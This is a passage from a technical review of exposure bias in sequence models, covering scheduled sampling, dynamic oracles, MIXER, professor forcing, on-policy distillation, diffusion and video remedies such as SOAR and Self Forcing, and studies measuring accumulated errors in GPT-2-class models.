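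This recovered a little over half of the loss on true German histories and added about half a point in normal use. Across four translation datasets, the transformers gained 0.47 to 0.59 points over plain scheduled sampling. The elastic version also did better at every tested combination of schedule and penalty strength, although estimating $F_j$ adds computation to training.

Human ratings show no sign that scheduled sampling made translations less fluent, as it should have if it had badly damaged the links between words. Annotators rated 100 translations from German on a five-point scale, and the average fluency scores were 4.69 for teacher forcing, 4.78 for scheduled sampling and 4.82 for the elastic version. These differences are small for a sample of 100 sentences.

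A simpler safeguard is to keep enough true histories in the training data, as Cen and colleagues do by training on the original sequences alongside the mixed ones. In the coin example, suppose the model supplied a fifth of the first symbols in the mixed sequences and both losses had equal weight. The model would then receive the true first symbol 90 percent of the time and learn a probability of 0.95, so the bias would be smaller but still present.

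Open-ended writing should be a harder case, since there is no source sentence to rely on. In *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty (2023) fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity on unseen articles was 13.4 with teacher forcing and 14.3 with scheduled sampling (lower is better). Huszár's proof predicts an increase, but the average loss per token rose by only about 0.065, so this model still made heavy use of its history.

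### Changing the target

The most direct repair is to use a dynamic oracle, a procedure that works out the best next step after whatever the model has actually produced. Ballesteros, Goldberg and colleagues (2016), in *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack LSTM Parser*, used one for a program that builds grammatical trees through a series of actions. When a mistake makes the correct tree unreachable, the oracle accepts any action that can still lead to the best remaining tree.

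During training, their parser sampled its actions instead of always taking the most probable one, because the network became accurate so early that its top choice was usually right and gave it few mistakes to learn from. Sampling unlikely actions somewhat more often helped further. With word representations learned in advance, the share of words attached to the right parent rose from 92.78 to 93.56 percent for English and from 86.94 to 87.65 percent for Chinese.

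Ballesteros and colleagues had to switch to a different set of parsing actions because an oracle for the original set would have made training several times slower. *Policy Gradient as a Proxy for Dynamic Oracles in Constituency Parsing* (2018) describes the general drawback that each parsing system needs its own specially designed oracle.

For speech recognition, Sabour and colleagues built an oracle from edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. In one of their examples, the reference is SUNDAY and the model has written SA. The A could be an extra letter, in which case U should come next, or a substitute for U, in which case N should. Either way, a perfect continuation leaves one error, so the training target gives U and N equal probability. Scheduled sampling would use only N as the target, because N is the third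 letter of the reference.

Their networks trained entirely on their own outputs from the first update, with no schedule. They had a character error rate of 3.1 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for both teacher forcing and well-tuned scheduled sampling. The 12.1 percent network from the same study also trained only on its own outputs, but with fixed targets. Versions of the oracle that chose a single best letter scored 3.3 or 3.8 percent, depending on how they broke ties. Most of the improvement from 12.1 percent must therefore come from matching the target to the history, not from allowing several answers. This is probably the clearest evidence that the problem with scheduled sampling is its target.

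However, an oracle can be no better than the score it uses. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has produced "I took a walk". Stopping there leaves one word missing, adding "walk" leaves one wrong word, and adding "long walk" leaves one extra word. All three results are one edit away from the reference, so an oracle that uses word-level edit distance would give the three continuations equal weight.

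BLEU seems to be a worse basis for a dynamic oracle. In a comment on *A Dagger by Any Other Name*, one of the researchers behind Ranzato and colleagues' method reports that they tried a BLEU oracle but left it out of their paper because it worked badly. The best-scoring completions were often ungrammatical, and the oracle kept giving frequent words such as "the" as the next target whenever the model had missed one.

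Xu and colleagues avoid the need for an oracle by letting each reference word match any position in the model's own translation. For a reference $y$ of $T$ words, a source sentence $x$ and a sampled translation $\tilde y$ of $T'$ words, they maximize

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T'}a_{tj}\,p_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde y_{<j},x),$$

where the weights $a_{tj}$ add up to 1 over $j$ and measure how well reference word $t$ fits position $j$. The reference word "walk" can then match the position after "I took a", where the model did write it. They add this to the ordinary loss on true histories. BLEU rose over teacher forcing by 0.5 points from German to English, 0.7 from English to German and 1.0 from Vietnamese to English. The gains were larger when the program considered fewer candidate translations at once, and so had less chance to recover from an early mistake.

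Lin and colleagues instead add a soft target. Their method runs the model twice on each training text, first with the true history and then with some of that history's tokens replaced by the model's own predictions. Besides the usual loss, an imitation loss penalizes the KL divergence from the first run's predictions to the second's at each position. The first run's predictions usually give some probability to synonyms, so they contain more information than a single correct word. The number of replaced tokens depends on how accurate the model already is on that text, so the method needs no schedule based on training time.

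On English-to-German translation, BLEU was 29.2 with teacher forcing, 29.5 with scheduled sampling and 30.1 with the full method. Without the imitation loss it was 29.6, so most of the gain came from that loss. But its target, the first run's predictions, is still based on the true history, not on the one the model receives in the second run. In the coin example, those predictions would not depend on the symbol the model had drawn, so the imitation loss does not remove the inconsistency Huszár identified.

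GPT-2 trained this way had a perplexity of 13.9, between those of the other two methods. It was also less likely to continue a repetition planted in its prompt, and it averaged a toxicity score of 0.286 on provocative prompts, compared with 0.358 for teacher forcing. Relying less on the prompt could produce both improvements, but it isn't an obvious explanation, because plain scheduled sampling had a worse perplexity and a toxicity score of 0.359.

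### Changing the gradient

*Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2017) addresses a different weakness. Suppose the reference is "The cat purrs" and the model writes "The dog barks". At the third word, scheduled sampling trains the model to make "purrs" more probable after "The dog". It would be better to make "dog" less probable, since that was the first mistake, but the third word's loss cannot do this because the algorithm treats "dog" as a fixed input.

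Choosing the top-scoring word is an abrupt operation. A small change in the scores usually has no effect on the choice, and then at some point the word switches. Goyal and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of all the words' embeddings:

$$\bar e=\sum_{y}e(y)\,\frac{\exp(\alpha\,s(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\alpha\,s(y'))}$$

Here $e(y)$ is the embedding of word $y$ and $s(y)$ is its score. With a large $\alpha$, the average is almost exactly the top word's embedding, but it changes smoothly with the scores. The loss on the third word can therefore adjust the scores of "dog" and "cat" at the second position.

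In German name recognition, F1 was 53.3 with teacher forcing, 54.8 with ordinary scheduled sampling and 56.3 with the smooth version. In German-to-English translation, the best smooth version used random draws and scored 20.6 BLEU, compared with 19.7 for ordinary scheduled sampling with random draws and 19.1 for teacher forcing. Training only on the model's own outputs worked for name recognition but was unstable for translation, which Goyal and colleagues attribute to the much larger number of possible translations. Misaligned targets could also contribute, since they can occur in translation but not in name recognition, where each word has one label.

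Xu and colleagues tried the smooth method on three translation tasks, and it did no better than ordinary scheduled sampling on any of them. For German to English, it scored 27.3 BLEU, against 27.5 for ordinary scheduled sampling and 27.4 for teacher forcing. Their teacher-forced model scored about 8 points higher than Goyal and colleagues' did, so the original gain may have depended on a weak baseline. The smooth method also still uses the recorded targets, and better gradients cannot make those targets fit the model's own history.

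## Training on whole outputs that the model generates

Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own words in the history but still takes each target word from the reference text, where it followed a different history. If the model instead generates a complete output and training scores it as a whole, individual words don't need targets. It is then harder to work out which words made the output good or bad.

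### Rewarding a finished sentence

Ranzato and colleagues did this with MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), which builds on a reinforcement learning algorithm called REINFORCE. The model writes a sentence $w^g_1,\dots,w^g_T$ and receives a reward $r$, which is the sentence's BLEU or ROUGE-2 score against the reference. The loss is the negative of the expected reward:

$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{w^g\sim p_\theta}\big[r(w^g_1,\dots,w^g_T)\big]$$

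BLEU jumps whenever a word changes, so the training program can't differentiate it. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of the words that the model drew instead. Let $o_t$ be the list of scores that the network converts into probabilities for word $t$. For one sampled sentence, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_t}=(r-b_t)\,\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid w^g_{<t})-\mathbf{1}(w^g_t)\big),$$

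where $\mathbf{1}(w^g_t)$ is 1 for the drawn word and 0 for all others, and $b_t$ is a baseline, the reward to expect at that point. Teacher forcing has the same second factor, with the true word in place of the drawn one. REINFORCE therefore uses the model's own word as the target. The update moves toward that word if the sentence scored above the baseline and away from it otherwise.

After the earlier prompt "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" 0.08. If it samples "that" and the finished sentence gets a reward of 0.2 against a baseline of 0.5, the gradient for "that" is (0.2 − 0.5) × (0.08 − 1) = 0.276, so the update lowers its score. The gradient for "all" is −0.3 × 0.44 = −0.132, so the update raises its score.

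In MIXER, a small linear model predicts the baseline from the network's internal state. The baseline reduces the noise in the gradient that comes from relying on a single sampled sentence for each update. Every word in the sentence still receives the same reward, so a good word in a bad sentence becomes less likely, an error that averages out only over many samples.

An untrained network choosing among 10,000 words almost never writes anything that earns a reward, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge. MIXER starts from teacher forcing and hands over the sentence from the end backward:

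1. Train with teacher forcing for 20 to 25 passes through the data.
2. For the next five passes, keep the true words and the usual loss for all but the last two or three positions. The model writes those itself, and REINFORCE trains them on the score of the whole sentence.
3. Move the boundary two or three positions earlier and train for another five passes.
4. Repeat until the model writes the entire sentence.

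The table gives test scores when the program always takes the most probable word.

| Task | Measure | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from a story's first sentence | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German-to-English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions | BLEU | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, scheduled sampling achieved most of MIXER's gain, which suggests that the gain came mainly from practice on generated histories. For headlines, scheduled sampling did worse than teacher forcing, so MIXER's 3.2-point gain probably came from the reward. This explanation also fits the BLEU scores of the headline models, which were 5.80 after training to maximize ROUGE-2, 8.16 after teacher forcing, and 9.32 after training to maximize BLEU. If the ROUGE-2 model had only become better at continuing from its own words, it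 should have improved on both measures.

### Making the two kinds of run look alike

*Professor Forcing* needs no score for the output. Its recurrent network runs in two ways during training, once on true histories and once on its own predictions, and the training program records the internal states and outputs of both runs. A second network, called a discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of recording apart. Let $D(b)$ be the probability it gives that recording $b$ came from a teacher-forced run. The main network then minimizes

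$$-\log p_\theta(x)-\log D(b_{\text{free}}),$$

where $x$ is a real sequence and $b_{\text{free}}$ is a recording of a run on the network's own predictions. The first term is the usual loss. The second is small when the discriminator mistakes the free run for a teacher-forced one.

A model with the correct probabilities would behave the same way in both modes, so the second term, unlike scheduled sampling, does not pull the model away from those probabilities. Internal states also change smoothly with the parameters, so gradients can flow back from the discriminator without REINFORCE. However, the two networks have to stay roughly matched. The discriminator guides the main network only while the discriminator's accuracy is above 75 percent, and the discriminator's training pauses when its accuracy is above 99 percent.

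Professor forcing showed its clearest gains on long sequences. One experiment trained networks on handwriting samples of 50 pen movements, enough for a few letters, and then had them generate 1,000. Volunteers preferred the professor forcing output in 77 percent of 768 blind comparisons. In another experiment, 29 listeners rated synthetic monk chants, each a sequence of 4,000 values, on a scale from 1 to 3. Professor forcing averaged 2.20 and teacher forcing 1.30, though each listener heard only five clips from each method.

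Professor forcing made no difference on speech sequences shorter than 100 steps, and it didn't help a model that predicted text word by word. A model that predicted text letter by letter improved only from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character and took three times as long to train. We would expect this pattern if professor forcing reduces errors that build up over a long run. But the handwriting comparison mixes the effect of professor forcing with the effect of longer training runs, because the professor-forced network trained on runs of 1,000 steps while the other network never trained on more than 50.

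### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student language model writes an answer and a teacher model scores every token of it. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the default loss as

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

This is the reversed divergence that Huszár considered impractical as a training objective, with the teacher in place of the real distribution. The substitution makes it practical because a teacher model can assign a probability to any text.

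The usual implementation, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* from October 2025, does not compute the whole sum over the vocabulary. The student writes an answer, and the teacher processes it in a single pass to find the probability it would have given to each token. The reward for a token is

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})-\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}).$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is about −2.3. If the teacher instead gives it 0.8, the reward is about +0.5. Averaged over the student's possible draws, this reward equals the negative of the KL divergence at that step.

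One of Thinking Machines Lab's examples is a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student solves as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get the heaviest penalties. The final answer is also wrong but gets no penalty, because the teacher assigns it a high probability after that reasoning. Per-token scores can therefore show where a mistake began, unlike a single reward for the whole answer.

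As in scheduled sampling, training ignores each token's effect on later ones. Thinking Machines Lab tried counting later rewards too and found no improvement.

### Reported costs and gains

The Qwen team at Alibaba compared ways to continue training a model that had already learned from teacher-written answers. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces these figures for AIME'24, a set of competition math problems:

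| Training | AIME'24 accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation instead | 74.4 | 1,800 |

In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, an eight-billion-parameter student reached 60 percent after training on 400,000 teacher-written answers. On-policy distillation raised this to 70 percent in about 150 updates. By extrapolation, reaching 70 percent with more teacher-written answers would take about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as on-policy distillation. The higher figure includes the computation used to write those answers.

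These comparisons leave out the computation needed to train the teacher. In a more informative experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained a model by reinforcement learning and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used 50 to 100 times less computation. On-policy distillation thus copies a skill with very little computation, but another model must first be trained to have that skill.

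The method spread quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using it or something close to it. The method can also transfer a teacher's habits to its student. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a run in which a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning without any reward for correct answers, while its performance held steady.

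### When the teacher's scores mislead

The teacher scores histories that the student generates, some of which the teacher itself might never generate. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must check how reliable the teacher is on those histories. A teacher trained by teacher forcing may have much the same weakness there that the distillation is meant to remove from the student.

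A stronger teacher does not always help. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. It reports that teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters from the same model family were indistinguishable to the student.

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes that the reversed divergence can also let a student settle on one way of solving a problem, because it does not penalize the student for never trying other good options.

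Generating text with the student during training takes time, as Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DistillLens*. Using the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of one per token also takes a lot of memory on long answers, according to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) reduces this memory use by keeping only the 16 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability at each position.

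### Whether the histories themselves matter

Switching from teacher-written answers to on-policy distillation usually changes both the loss and the histories, so it is unclear how much each change contributes to the gains. In *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed only the histories. Their model is a retriever that finds the passages needed to answer a question one at a time and adds each one to its next search query. A wrong passage stays in the query for the rest of the search.

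With teacher forcing, 70 percent of histories on questions that need four passages contained a wrong passage by the third step. Qiu and colleagues deleted the wrong passages from the queries to test whether they did harm, and the chance of finding a needed passage next rose from 20.8 to 32.1 percent. The questions were the same both times, so differences in difficulty can't explain the gain.

Their remedy is DAgger, with the expert's choices computed from the passages already known to be needed. Before each pass through the training data, the current retriever runs a search for every question. After any history, the correct next step is to retrieve the earliest needed passage still missing, but the loss does not penalize retrieving another needed passage first. Histories from these searches make up half of the training examples, and true histories make up the rest.

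The new retriever found complete evidence more often, and nearly all of the advantage appeared after mistakes. Training on true histories with wrong passages inserted gave about half of the improvement. Training on the retriever's own histories, collected once at the start, gave only slightly more. The rest came from collecting new histories before every pass, as the retriever changed.

Thinking Machines Lab saw a related effect when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of the model's own answers. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, although training on its own answers might be expected to leave it unchanged. The proposed explanation is that random variation in each batch shifts the model slightly, so the answers no longer come from its current version.

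### What reinforcement learning leaves

Developers commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete solutions and a program or another model grades them. Every history in this training comes from the current model, which removes the mismatch between inputs in training and in use for the prompts and lengths used in training. The model may still predict poorly after those histories, because it has to learn from the grades.

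A grade carries little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that reinforcement learning provides a fixed number of bits per attempt, regardless of length, while on-policy distillation provides an amount proportional to the number of tokens. If a model gives a wrong answer after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the grade records the failure but not where it occurred.

The model must also succeed some of the time before there is anything to reinforce. If it never goes back to correct a wrong assumption, training has no examples of recovery to reward. A teacher's token scores or a set of corrected examples could help the model learn to recover.

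The model isn't trained on histories it doesn't generate, such as answers longer than the training limit or histories containing mistakes that arise only on unfamiliar tasks. As the model improves, it also stops making its old errors, so it is no longer trained to recover from them. Qiu and colleagues kept true histories in half of their data because their retriever seldom reached long correct histories on hard questions by itself.

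### Mistakes between denoising steps

Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, don't write from left to right, but they have a version of the same problem. They start from pure noise and remove it over dozens of steps. In a common form, training mixes a real image $z_0$ with random noise $z_1$,

$$z_\sigma=(1-\sigma)z_0+\sigma z_1,$$

and the network learns to predict the direction $z_1-z_0$ from the mixture. Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, from 0 for a clean image to 1 for pure noise. To generate an image, the program repeatedly moves a short distance against the predicted direction, and each result becomes the next input.

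In training, every mixture contains a real image. During generation, only the initial noise is sure to match training, because each later input depends on the network's own predictions. In *SOAR*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame this mismatch for familiar faults such as malformed hands and wrong numbers of objects. An early error can lock in the wrong layout, and later steps then add detail to it.

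In 2023, Ning and colleagues proposed input perturbation, an early remedy that adds small random disturbances to the training inputs so that the network also learns from states slightly off the ideal path. Qin and colleagues report that this improved image quality. But the disturbances are random and may not resemble the errors the network makes.

SOAR uses the network's own errors:

1. Mix a real image with noise and train on the mixture as usual.
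2. Take one generation step from that mixture with the current network, treating the result as a fixed input.
3. Mix the result back toward the same noise $z_1$ by random amounts, to get several states that are slightly off the path.
4. Train the network to head from each of these states to the original image.

If $z'$ is such a state at noise level $\sigma$, the direction that leads exactly to the image satisfies $z'-\sigma v=z_0$, so the target is

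$$v=\frac{z'-z_0}{\sigma}.$$

For example, suppose an image is a single number, with $z_0=0$, $z_1=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. The ideal state is 0.5 and the usual target is 1. If the network's error puts the state at 0.6, following the usual target would lead to 0.1. The corrected target is 1.2, which leads back to 0.

Like scheduled sampling, SOAR keeps a recorded target after changing the input, so Huszár's objection could also apply. A disturbed state might fit a different image better than the original. The risk is smaller in SOAR because the state comes from the same image and noise and is only one step off the path. Qin and colleagues also tried new noise in step 3, which took states further from the path and lowered accuracy on two of their tests.

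They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, on about 286,000 captioned images. GenEval measures whether pictures contain the objects and arrangements in the prompt, and OCR measures whether written words appear correctly.

| Training | GenEval | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| SOAR | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Both methods had 10,000 updates, but each SOAR update also trains on the extra states, so some of the gain could come from the additional computation. Qin and colleagues have not yet measured whether SOAR makes the images less varied.

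In a separate test on attractive images, SOAR reached an aesthetic score of 5.94, against 5.87 for a reinforcement learning method called Flow-GRPO. SOAR had an advantage in this comparison because it could change every parameter, while Flow-GRPO trained only a small added set. Reinforcement learning can achieve much larger gains when developers target one particular score. Qin and colleagues cite a GenEval score of 0.95 for Flow-GRPO on the same base model.

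### Diffusion models that write text

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, usually beginning with their most confident predictions. In training, they receive real text with some tokens blanked out and predict the missing ones in a single step. When they generate text, they have to predict the remaining tokens from ones they filled in themselves.

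Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *MemDLM*, measure the mismatch as a ratio. They take the loss on true tokens when the visible tokens are the model's own predictions and divide it by the loss when the visible tokens come from the real text. With standard training, this ratio rises steeply as more of the response is filled in. It probably overstates the problem, because a model that has begun a good but different answer will also give low probability to the rest of the recorded one.

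MemDLM gives the network a small set of temporary parameters. For each training text, it adjusts these parameters in two steps, first on a harder version with extra tokens blanked out and then on the ordinary version. It then trains the main parameters with the temporary ones in place. The ratio rose much more slowly after this training, even when the model ran without the temporary parameters.

On a test that requires following chains of variable assignments through about 8,000 tokens, one model's accuracy rose from 78.8 to 94.8 percent without the temporary parameters and to 95.8 percent with them. At 32,000 tokens, accuracy rose only from 9.5 to 10.4 percent without them and to 11.4 percent with them. Training took 2.1 times as long.

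These gains probably don't come mainly from fixing exposure bias. Every visible token in the two adjustment steps is still a true one, so the model is trained to fill in text in stages but never on its own mistakes. The tests also mostly require finding facts in a long prompt that someone else wrote. Pei and colleagues partly credit the temporary parameters, which act as a second memory and leave the main network less to keep track of.

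### Video generated piece by piece

Some video models combine both kinds of sequence. They generate a video in chunks of a few frames, each conditioned on the chunks before it, and produce each chunk by removing noise in steps. Errors can therefore pass from one denoising step to the next and from one chunk to the next. Over time, these errors often make colors too strong or edges too sharp.

Standard training conditions each chunk of video on real earlier frames. A variant called diffusion forcing adds noise to those frames, but they still come from real video. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model generate the whole video during training, as it would in use. It then compares the distribution of finished videos with the distribution they should match, so no frame needs a recorded target.

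The main version of the method minimizes the reverse KL divergence using two other networks. One estimates how to change a noisy video to make it more typical of good video, and the other estimates how to make it more typical of the generator's current output. The difference between these estimates gives the direction of the generator's update. The first network is a larger pretrained video model, so the method requires no video data and resembles on-policy distillation.

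Huang and colleagues limit the computation needed to generate whole videos during training by using only four denoising steps per chunk and calculating gradients through one of them, chosen at random. The model still processes all positions within a chunk in parallel. Training took about 1.5 hours on 64 H100 processors, and each update took about as long as with teacher forcing.

The controlled comparison below uses the same base model and five-second videos. The scores come from VBench, an automatic test of visual quality and match to the prompt, and higher scores are better. The models generated either one or three compressed frames at a time.

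| Histories in training | Loss | Three frames at a time | One frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Usual denoising loss | 83.58 | 80.34 |
| Real | Whole-video matching | 82.32 | 78.12 |
| Real with added noise | Whole-video matching | 82.76 | 80.56 |
| The model's own | Whole-video matching | 84.31 | 84.26 |

The second and fourth rows have the same loss, so the gap between them shows the effect of the training histories, which MIXER's results could not isolate. The gap is 2.0 points when the models generate three frames at a time and 6.1 when they generate one. Generating single frames triples the number of chances to pass an error on, and only the model trained on its own histories kept its quality.

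The finished model produces 17 frames per second after a delay of 0.69 seconds. The original model, which denoises all frames of a video together, produces 0.78 frames per second after a delay of 103 seconds. Their VBench scores are almost the same. Much of the speedup comes from fewer denoising steps, and a competing method trained on noisy real histories is equally fast.

To generate videos longer than five seconds, the model keeps only the most recent frames in memory. At first this caused severe flickering, because the model had always had access to the opening frame, which has a special encoding. Hiding that frame for part of training largely fixed the flicker. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines in videos much longer than those used in training.

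Part of the reason may be that Self Forcing treats all earlier chunks as fixed when it trains the current one, as *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out. The model learns to continue from flawed frames, but the gradient from an error in a late chunk can't change how the model generates the early chunk that led to the error.

Other successors aim to generate longer videos. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (2026) cites two methods for generating long videos in real time, LongLive and Rolling Forcing, and *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) mentions others that generate videos about a minute long. *Trajectory Forcing* also notes that researchers have seen shifting colors and blur even in models trained on their own rollouts, and concludes that the mismatch is not the only cause of declining quality. It suggests that models lose useful information by conditioning only on finished chunks and not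 on the intermediate stages of denoising. When a video runs past the training length, however, some mismatch remains, because the model has not trained on histories that long.

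## What has been measured in language models

Two studies of small language models reached opposite conclusions about exposure bias. Tianxing He and colleagues found that a model wrote almost as well after its own text as after real text, while Arora and colleagues found that errors grew almost quadratically with the length of the text. Both studies tested models far weaker than today's. Newer experiments mostly use long tasks with correct answers, because mistakes are easier to count in them.

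### Swapping real text for the model's own

He et al. trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. They gave it the first 20 words of an article plus a continuation of 20 to 60 words, taken from the article or written by the model. The model wrote 20 more words, which they scored by BLEU against real Wikipedia text. If exposure bias does harm, the new words should score higher after a real continuation, and the advantage should grow as the continuation gets longer.

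The table gives the score after a real continuation divided by the score after another kind, so values above 1 indicate harm.

| Length of continuation | Model's own words | Real words in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.998 | 1.059 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 1.070 |
| 40 | 1.003 | 1.082 |
| 50 | 0.998 | 1.093 |
| 60 | 1.001 | 1.102 |

Feeding the model its own words caused no measurable harm at any length. On four other scores, the ratio never exceeded 1.008. The ratio showed a hint of growth only on a measure of variety, where it rose from 1.002 to 1.008.

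BLEU is an insensitive measure here, since even a history of scrambled words lowered it by only 6 to 10 percent. A phrase that resembles Wikipedia text scores well whether or not it fits what came before. So He and colleagues also compared probabilities for the next word. They treated a 16-layer model as the true distribution, generated a training set from it, and trained a 4-layer model on that set. They could then use the 16-layer model to compute the correct probabilities after any history, including a strange one.

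The small model's predictions, measured by Jensen-Shannon divergence, were 1 to 3 percent further from the truth after its own text than after true text. After shuffled text, they were almost 90 percent further away. The gap after the model's own text did not grow as the history got longer, even in extra tests with histories of up to 100 words.

Human raters agreed, giving the new words an average quality score of 3.59 after 60 of the model's own words and 3.61 after 60 real ones, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their ratings for how well the new words fitted the context were about 0.12 lower after the model's own text, and this gap again did not clearly grow. Part of the gap may arise because it is harder to fit well with a flawed passage.

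Tianxing He and colleagues suggest that self-recovery, a model's return to normal output after a flawed history, prevents errors from building up. To test this, they gave the model shuffled words and let it write for a while before scoring its output. The damage from the shuffled words shrank the longer the model wrote.

This is good evidence that bad text does not always lead to worse text, but the recovery may not involve any correction. The shuffled words get further back as the model writes, so a model that relies mostly on recent words would recover anyway. As He and colleagues acknowledge, a model that ignored its history would pass all these tests. A model can also return to fluent prose while still getting the facts wrong. For example, after writing a wrong birth date, it may go on to describe a childhood in the wrong century.

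### Adding up the errors

Arora and colleagues tested the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They gave it 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and let each text run to at most 512 tokens. At every position, they computed the KL divergence from the GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia, their stand-in for the true distribution, to the model's prediction. The regret, $R$, is the sum of these divergences over a text.

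Over $T$ tokens with an average divergence of $\varepsilon$ on real text, the exposure bias is $R-T\varepsilon$. The excess error expresses it as a percentage of $T\varepsilon$:

$$\text{excess}=100\times\frac{R-T\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon}$$

| Decoding method | Excess error (%) | Repetition of four-token sequences (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 70 | 0.81 |
| Always the most probable token (greedy) | 61 | 0.90 |
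| Sampling from the smallest set with 94% of the probability | 49 | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39 | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35 | 0.17 |
| Sampling with extra randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25 | 0.16 |

Real text scores 0.03 on the same measure of repetition. The excess grew roughly in proportion to length, so the regret itself grew almost quadratically, which Arora and colleagues take as confirmation of the theory from imitation learning. But the quadratic part was small. With greedy decoding, the regret was 1.6 times $T\varepsilon$, while the bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ would allow 500 times $T\varepsilon$ for a 500-token text. (Elsewhere the paper puts the greedy excess at over 70 percent, which hardly changes the comparison.)

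The model and its one-step error were the same in every row, so the differences must come from the histories each decoding method produces. Arora and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors probably cause the repetitive text that greedy decoding is known for. In one of their examples, the model keeps repeating a sentence about a naval blockade.

The cause could also run the other way, since always choosing the most probable word may start a loop that then becomes a history unlike any real text. Repetition also tends to sustain itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the more often a sentence appears in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. The paper describes a similar effect in agents built on small models, which often repeat a command that has just failed.

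The temperature 1.2 row supports this reading. That setting makes improbable words more common, which should move the history further from real text, yet it gave the lowest excess of all. For this model, loops seem to have done more damage than improbable words.

### Why both results can hold

The measures in the two studies are more alike than they look, because both are increases in error on the model's own histories. With plain sampling, He and colleagues found an increase of 1 to 3 percent for their 4-layer model, while Arora and colleagues found an increase of 39 percent.

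Length probably explains much of the difference. If the excess under plain sampling grew linearly to 39 percent at 512 tokens, it would have been less than 5 percent at 60 tokens, where most of the tests by He and colleagues stopped. An excess that small would be hard to distinguish from random variation in some of their measurements.

KL divergence is also far more sensitive to serious misjudgments. Suppose the next word has a true probability of 0.5. If the model's estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.001, that word's contribution to the KL divergence rises from 1.15 to 3.11, while the difference between the true and estimated probabilities rises only from 0.45 to 0.499. The distances that He and colleagues used have a fixed maximum, so a few terrible predictions cannot dominate the average.

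The two experiments also used different stand-ins for the truth. In the experiment with the 4-layer model, the stand-in generated that model's training data. In the GPT-2 experiment, the stand-in was fine-tuned on Wikipedia, while GPT-2 itself was trained only on general web text. Part of the 39 percent may therefore reflect the difference between Wikipedia and general web text.

Neither study tested models on unfamiliar kinds of text, where exposure bias may matter more. Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked it to hallucinations (fluent output that the source sentence does not support) when machine translation systems translate text unlike their training data. The link is plausible because a system that can't interpret the source has little to rely on except its own previous words. Arora and colleagues consider the link weak because Wang and Sennrich had no formal measure of exposure bias.

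### A task that is hard only because it is long

With open-ended text, it is often unclear what counts as an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by having models keep a running sum. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to the total and reports the result.

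Turn accuracy measures whether each turn is correct given the total the model reported on the previous turn. If the correct total is 47 and the model writes 48, that turn is wrong. If the next word is worth 5 and the model writes 53, the second turn is right, because 48 + 5 = 53. The measure therefore counts only new mistakes, not those carried over from earlier turns.

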